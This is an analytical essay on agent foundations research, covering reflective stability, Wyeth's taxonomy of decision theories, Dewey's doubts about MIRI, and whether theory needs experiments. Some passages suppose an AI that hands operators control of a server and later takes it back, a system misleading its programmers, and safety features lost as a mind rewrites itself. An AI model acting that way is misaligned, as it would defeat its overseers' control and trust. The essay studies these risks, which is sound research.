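A feature of a mind is reflectively stable if the mind would keep it when free to rewrite itself. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment researchers have mostly misunderstood why this matters, by treating it as a question about guarantees or ideal rationality. He starts from the idea that a highly capable mind must be able to produce new knowledge, which involves deep changes to how it works. In a mind that changes this much, he argues, strong goals act on everything, including its architecture, its concepts and any limits its designers imposed, so no feature lasts unless it has to.

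If each rewrite has a 1% chance of removing an unprotected safety feature, the feature has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Someone might work out what trust or corrigibility is, but if they don't know which parts of a mind last, they can't tell whether their solution depends on a part that will soon disappear. In the comments on *We are confused about agency*, Benson-Tilsen wrote that such a person has "no coordinates" for what the mind really is.

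In 2023 he had asked a related question, about what determines a mind's final effects on the world. He focused on final effects because a mind might later reverse anything that can be reversed. For example, an AI system that gives its operators control of a server may be able to take back control a year later, so a year of good behaviour doesn't show what the system will eventually do.

Benson-Tilsen thinks some features of a mind can be permanent. For example, he believes he could decide now never to torture anyone pointlessly, and would keep to that however much he changed himself, unless someone else tampered with his mind. He expects most minds to converge on some features, such as Bayesian reasoning, while others last because a particular mind chooses to keep them. The core theory he wants would cover these lasting features and the features that determine a mind's ultimate effects.

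Researchers can sometimes use a narrow model to identify what lasts, as Everitt and colleagues did with the utility function of a chess-playing agent. But their model assumes the agent chooses perfectly, and Tětek and colleagues showed how much damage small errors can do.

Wyeth replied that alignment needs its own specific concepts. When Benson-Tilsen said those concepts were central to what a mind is, Wyeth answered "maybe", but still wanted researchers to aim at trust directly.

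Benson-Tilsen had estimated, with admittedly made-up numbers, that about a quarter of the core theory would be about alignment and about half of alignment would belong to the core theory. Taken literally, these numbers make the core theory twice as large as the theory of alignment. Someone who finished the core theory would have spent three-quarters of the effort on other things and would still have half of alignment left to do. That favours Wyeth if researchers can work on the overlap directly, but Benson-Tilsen believes they can recognise the overlap only after understanding most of the rest.

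Wyeth could respond by adding stability to the narrow problem and requiring a kind of corrigibility that an agent would choose to keep. But to prove that a design meets this requirement, researchers would have to know which rewrites the agent might consider and how it would judge them. The chess model's definition includes both, but nobody can list them for a trained neural network.

Another commenter thought people needed to know more than either man was asking for. Before it made sense to attempt the mechanics of alignment, they would have to understand many things about minds much better than evolution and genetics explain biology. The commenter compared the level required to understanding mitochondria and DNA transcription well enough to build simple working versions from scratch. Like Wyeth, the commenter disliked the slogan "we are confused about agency", because it suggests that expected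 utility may be wrong even for ideal agents. The commenter saw the real obstacle as the practical science of minds being far less advanced than condensed matter physics.

A compact theory might not remove that obstacle, since knowing the principle of natural selection isn't enough to build a mitochondrion. But the comment doesn't support working on corrigibility now either. If the commenter is right, researchers who start from a safety problem and those who start from agents in general both lack a large body of detailed knowledge about how minds work.

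### Theories of actions, policies and agents

Wyeth separates theories of rational agents by what they tell the agent or its designer to choose. His categories are easiest to see in the case of a chess program:

| Kind of theory | Question about a chess program | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Action theory | Which move is best in this position? | Expected utility maximisation, AIXI |
| Policy theory | Which rule for choosing moves is best if the opponent may have read it? | Updateless decision theory |
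| Agent theory | What is the best program to install on this particular machine? | Bounded optimality |

An action theory leaves out the possibility that others respond to how the agent decides, not just to what it does. A policy theory includes this possibility but usually leaves out the resources needed for computing. An agent theory covers the agent's physical construction, including its limited time and memory.

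Every real AI system is physical, so an action theory always leaves something out. Wyeth still expects action theories to be the most useful for building and understanding advanced AI. He doubts that all the remaining problems have exact solutions, and thinks people can build the first aligned AI without solving them all. He admits hope may influence this view, because he worries the situation is unwinnable if he is wrong.

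Wyeth knows of no practical application of any policy theory. One of them, functional decision theory, tells an agent to choose as if its choice determined the output of every copy of its decision procedure. He is fairly convinced that this is correct where it applies, but thinks it rarely beats ordinary decision theory unless the agents are simple programs that somebody can copy exactly. The choices of two large neural networks with slightly different training may not be connected in this way, or neither network may be able to work out the connection.

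### Three standards of usefulness

Wyeth first asks whether the arbitrary choices in a theory's definitions matter. They matter little in the theory of computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute the same functions whether its tape has two symbols or twenty, and whether the tape extends in one direction or both. He also wants a theory to still work approximately when its assumptions are slightly wrong. Linear algebra is useful partly because most things people want to optimise are at least approximately linear.

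He also wants the agent to be able to learn whatever the theory leaves unspecified. Suppose one person expects a coin to land heads 90% of the time and another expects 10%, and each is as confident as if they had seen ten tosses. After 1,000 more tosses with 500 heads, their estimates are 50.4% and 49.6%. The theory doesn't specify a starting opinion, but after enough evidence the starting opinion has little effect on the estimate.

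His last standard is that the theory should have a continuous form, so developers can train a system by many small adjustments. Suppose a chess program scores two moves at 2 and 3 and always plays the higher-scoring move, but the lower-scoring move is better. Raising the lower score by 0.1 doesn't change its play, so training gets no signal that the adjustment was an improvement. If the program instead picks moves at random by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the same adjustment raises the chance of the better move from 26.9% to 28.9%. Wyeth expects this standard to be controversial and isn't sure why continuous methods work so much better in practice, but nearly all modern machine learning relies on them.

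By these standards, it is clear why Markov decision processes have been so useful despite being less elegant than AIXI. In a Markov decision process, the value of a situation s is

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

where r is the immediate reward for action a and P gives the probability of each next situation s′. Nothing in the formula refers to how the agent reached s. If a game has 1,000 situations and four actions, the agent has to learn only 4,000 values. An agent that treated every history as different would face about 10³² of them after 20 steps with four actions and ten possible observations. Developers can also use a neural network to estimate the values and improve it gradually. According to Wyeth, some of the resulting methods work acceptably even when a task slightly breaks the assumption, as happens in robotics.

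AIXI's method of prediction also meets the standards fairly well. Changing the universal computer in its definition changes the length of every hypothesis by at most a fixed amount, which limits the total extra error no matter how long the predictions continue. Wyeth argues that transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, succeed because their training is a stable, continuous version of the same prediction problem.

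AIXI's choice of actions does less well. If the universal computer is badly chosen, the shortest hypotheses might describe worlds where any unfamiliar action leads to disaster, and AIXI would never experiment enough to learn that it isn't in one. The known guarantees that it will learn to act well hold only for restricted sets of environments. Wyeth hopes that long records of past interactions could make up for this. He also sees the search methods of game-playing programs such as DeepMind's MuZero as a partly continuous version of AIXI's planning.

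The general theories that take limits on computation most seriously, those that include physical limits, do worst by Wyeth's standards. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring describe an agent as a pattern of bits on a Turing machine's tape and ask which pattern would earn the most reward over its lifetime. Wyeth sees no reason for the answer to stay the same on a different universal machine, and the best pattern overall might not work in the actual universe. He makes the same complaint about Russell's theory, though it only partly applies to the asymptotic version. He knows of no algorithm inspired by theories like Orseau and Ring's.

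Wyeth's standards don't automatically favour problem-driven models, however. The Boltzmann model of human choice has an excellent continuous form, but a learner can't work out its rationality parameter β from choices alone, because doubling β and halving every reward predicts the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate showed that the model can also fail badly when its assumptions are slightly wrong. A model can be easy to train with and still mislead the system about its goal, so the standards measure practical usefulness much better than they measure safety.

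### Dewey's doubts in 2017

People have long asked whether any of these theories helps with real systems. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, published his view of MIRI's research on "highly reliable agent design". He used the phrase for work that tries to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way, including logical uncertainty, decision theory and trust in successors. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) called this research one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

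Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for this research. The version he found most convincing was that designers who don't know how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes, that even minor mistakes could be catastrophic, and that people may be unable to intervene once a system is powerful enough. He agreed that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying. But he gave the research only about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it matured while little other alignment work was done. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches.

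His main reason was that he hadn't found any case in which someone had used a complete theoretical description of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker benefit. He thought someone might be able to describe a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff's method and still learn nothing about how it would fail.

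Dewey also noted that few AI researchers were enthusiastic. This is weaker evidence, as his own example shows. He was confident that MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy, even though it had won surprisingly few supporters among professional philosophers.

Dewey instead preferred training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach he supported largely with Christiano's arguments. A system needs only a rough model of human preferences to predict that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. If it has also learned to ask when unsure, people may be able to correct its remaining errors. Dewey added that if these methods did need a deeper theory of reasoning, failures in earlier systems would probably reveal this in time, although some dangerous failures might appear only in very capable systems.

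Soares replied that MIRI was concerned about choices that look small early on but later make a system very hard to align. He compared them to the decision by the designers of the programming language C, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. That choice was still a major source of security flaws decades later. He thought most serious design flaws were more likely to result in a system that didn't work, or one that its developers could see was misaligned but couldn't fix, than to cause a catastrophe.

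He also explained why MIRI's open problems didn't correspond to particular disasters. Any system that reasons about the physical world must deal with facts it hasn't had time to deduce, so a theory of logical uncertainty might help with many different failures, such as a system misleading its programmers. This makes the research harder to judge, because no single failure can show that a theory meant to help a little with many of them was needed or that it worked.

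Dewey still wanted somebody to do the research, partly because few others would fund it. In *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a discussion of his post, Victoria Krakovna similarly argued that MIRI was useful because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions.

Dewey thought the theories would be less likely to apply if advanced AI arrived soon, because it would then probably resemble the machine learning of the time. The most capable systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data and then adjusted with human feedback, so he was right about the resemblance. People can't yet verify what such systems are trying to do, so their success at many tasks doesn't show that he was also right about alignment.

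### Whether agent foundations needs experiments

Altair reopened the question in *Agent foundations*, posted on 17 August 2025. He wrote that he spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt that he needed to run an experiment next. He argued that scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, whereas with AI people already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know what phenomena will follow. Powerful agents don't exist yet, building one to study would be too dangerous, and he doesn't think current models display what he is trying to understand.

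Altair prefers the comparison with computer science, where much of the theory of computation came before general-purpose computers, and much of the theory of quantum computing came before quantum computers. Two commenters questioned his description of Alan Turing as someone trying to build better machines. As they understood it, Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics, and the practical work came later. Altair said he wasn't very confident about the history.

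The longest reply came from an anonymous critic, who thought Altair was generalising from rare successes. People remember the pure mathematics that later proved useful, the critic argued, and forget the far larger amount that never did. Computation may be unusual in having such a clean definition. The critic also pointed out that Altair can study two kinds of partly agent-like system, people and current AI models. If his theory has no implications for either, the critic saw little reason to trust it about the first powerful AI, which Soares himself expects to be a mess of badly organised parts.

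The commenter aysja answered that thinking alone had produced many important concepts, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an irregular crystal. Aysja added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that counting failures leaves out how valuable the successes were. The critic replied that these ideas succeeded because scientists later tested and corrected them.

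Altair then narrowed his claim, saying that by "experiments" he had meant things like running code on neural networks, not all contact with reality. He said he constantly worried about whether his assumptions were realistic, and would look for concrete applications once he had a theory that made strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have one yet, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

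This answers the charge that he doesn't care about evidence, but not the critic's best point, which is that observations can help researchers choose what to prove as well as test what they have proved. Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, cited Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's energy use to its size. Biologists noticed the pattern first, and theorists later derived it from the way the body's networks distribute resources. Bagiński thought it was an open question whether the theory of agents would look more like this or more like the theory of computation.

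### Predictions about trained models

Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, because both study extreme conditions that nobody can test. He asked for testable predictions about current or near-future systems. Altair said his theory was meant to produce them eventually, and Wyeth offered one he had already made.

Wyeth had predicted that language models could do reasonably well at a task taken from the theory behind AIXI. The task uses sequences generated by randomly chosen programs, so patterns that short programs can produce turn up more often. Given the start of a sequence, a model must predict the rest without further training. In the comments on *Agent foundations*, Wyeth reported that models apparently do this fairly well. He also mentioned a 2025 paper by Peter Bloem, which he hadn't yet studied, that apparently found that, conversely, training a model on similar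 data first made it better at predicting ordinary text.

Wyeth called the evidence "very loose". The results fit his view that language models approximate Solomonoff's method, but any good general predictor should do well on sequences that are mostly simple, whether or not it weighs hypotheses as Solomonoff described. A sharper test would use sequences for which Solomonoff's method and another plausible predictor make different predictions.

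Even if the prediction clearly succeeded, that would support only part of AIXI, because the prediction covers how models learn patterns but not their goals or whether they would accept correction. The theory also assumes unlimited computation, so a success wouldn't be evidence that a general theory of limited agents applies to trained models.

Problem-driven models connect more directly to training, at least where they describe people. The two repairs from 2025 and 2026, varying β and training the raters, were meant for methods that developers already use on language models. The theorems about self-modification have no comparable connection, because they depend on facts about an agent's utility function or decision rule that nobody can read from a trained network. Starting from a safety problem therefore doesn't guarantee that a theory will apply to real systems, and it seems to matter more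 whether the theory uses quantities that developers can measure.

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for early applications. One who works on natural abstractions (the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts) said that anyone trying to apply that work directly to language models was probably deeply confused. This researcher plans to work out the whole core of the theory of agency before putting it into practice.

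### If powerful AI arrives soon

That plan needs time. Wyeth suggests that decision theory from five years ago should typically be turning into machine learning papers today, because researchers have to test a theory before they can rely on it. On that schedule, if Altair finished a theory in 2028, the first practical papers would appear in about 2033. Someone who expects extremely capable AI before then should doubt that even a correct theory will affect how people build it.

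Short timelines also reduce the value of some narrow research. The work on human feedback can affect the next model, but an exact definition of corrigibility might take as long to find and test as a general theory. Benson-Tilsen's objection also becomes more pressing, because if AI systems will soon be able to redesign themselves, people have less time to find out whether a safety property that works today will last.

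Researchers who think a general theory is necessary therefore have a strong reason to want AI development to slow down. Wyeth was uncomfortable with "we are confused about agency" being used to support that conclusion. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair wrote that one more person would do more good by slowing down AI than by joining his field. He stays in the field because he thinks he is unusually well suited to theory, and he hopes others will eventually get the policy right.
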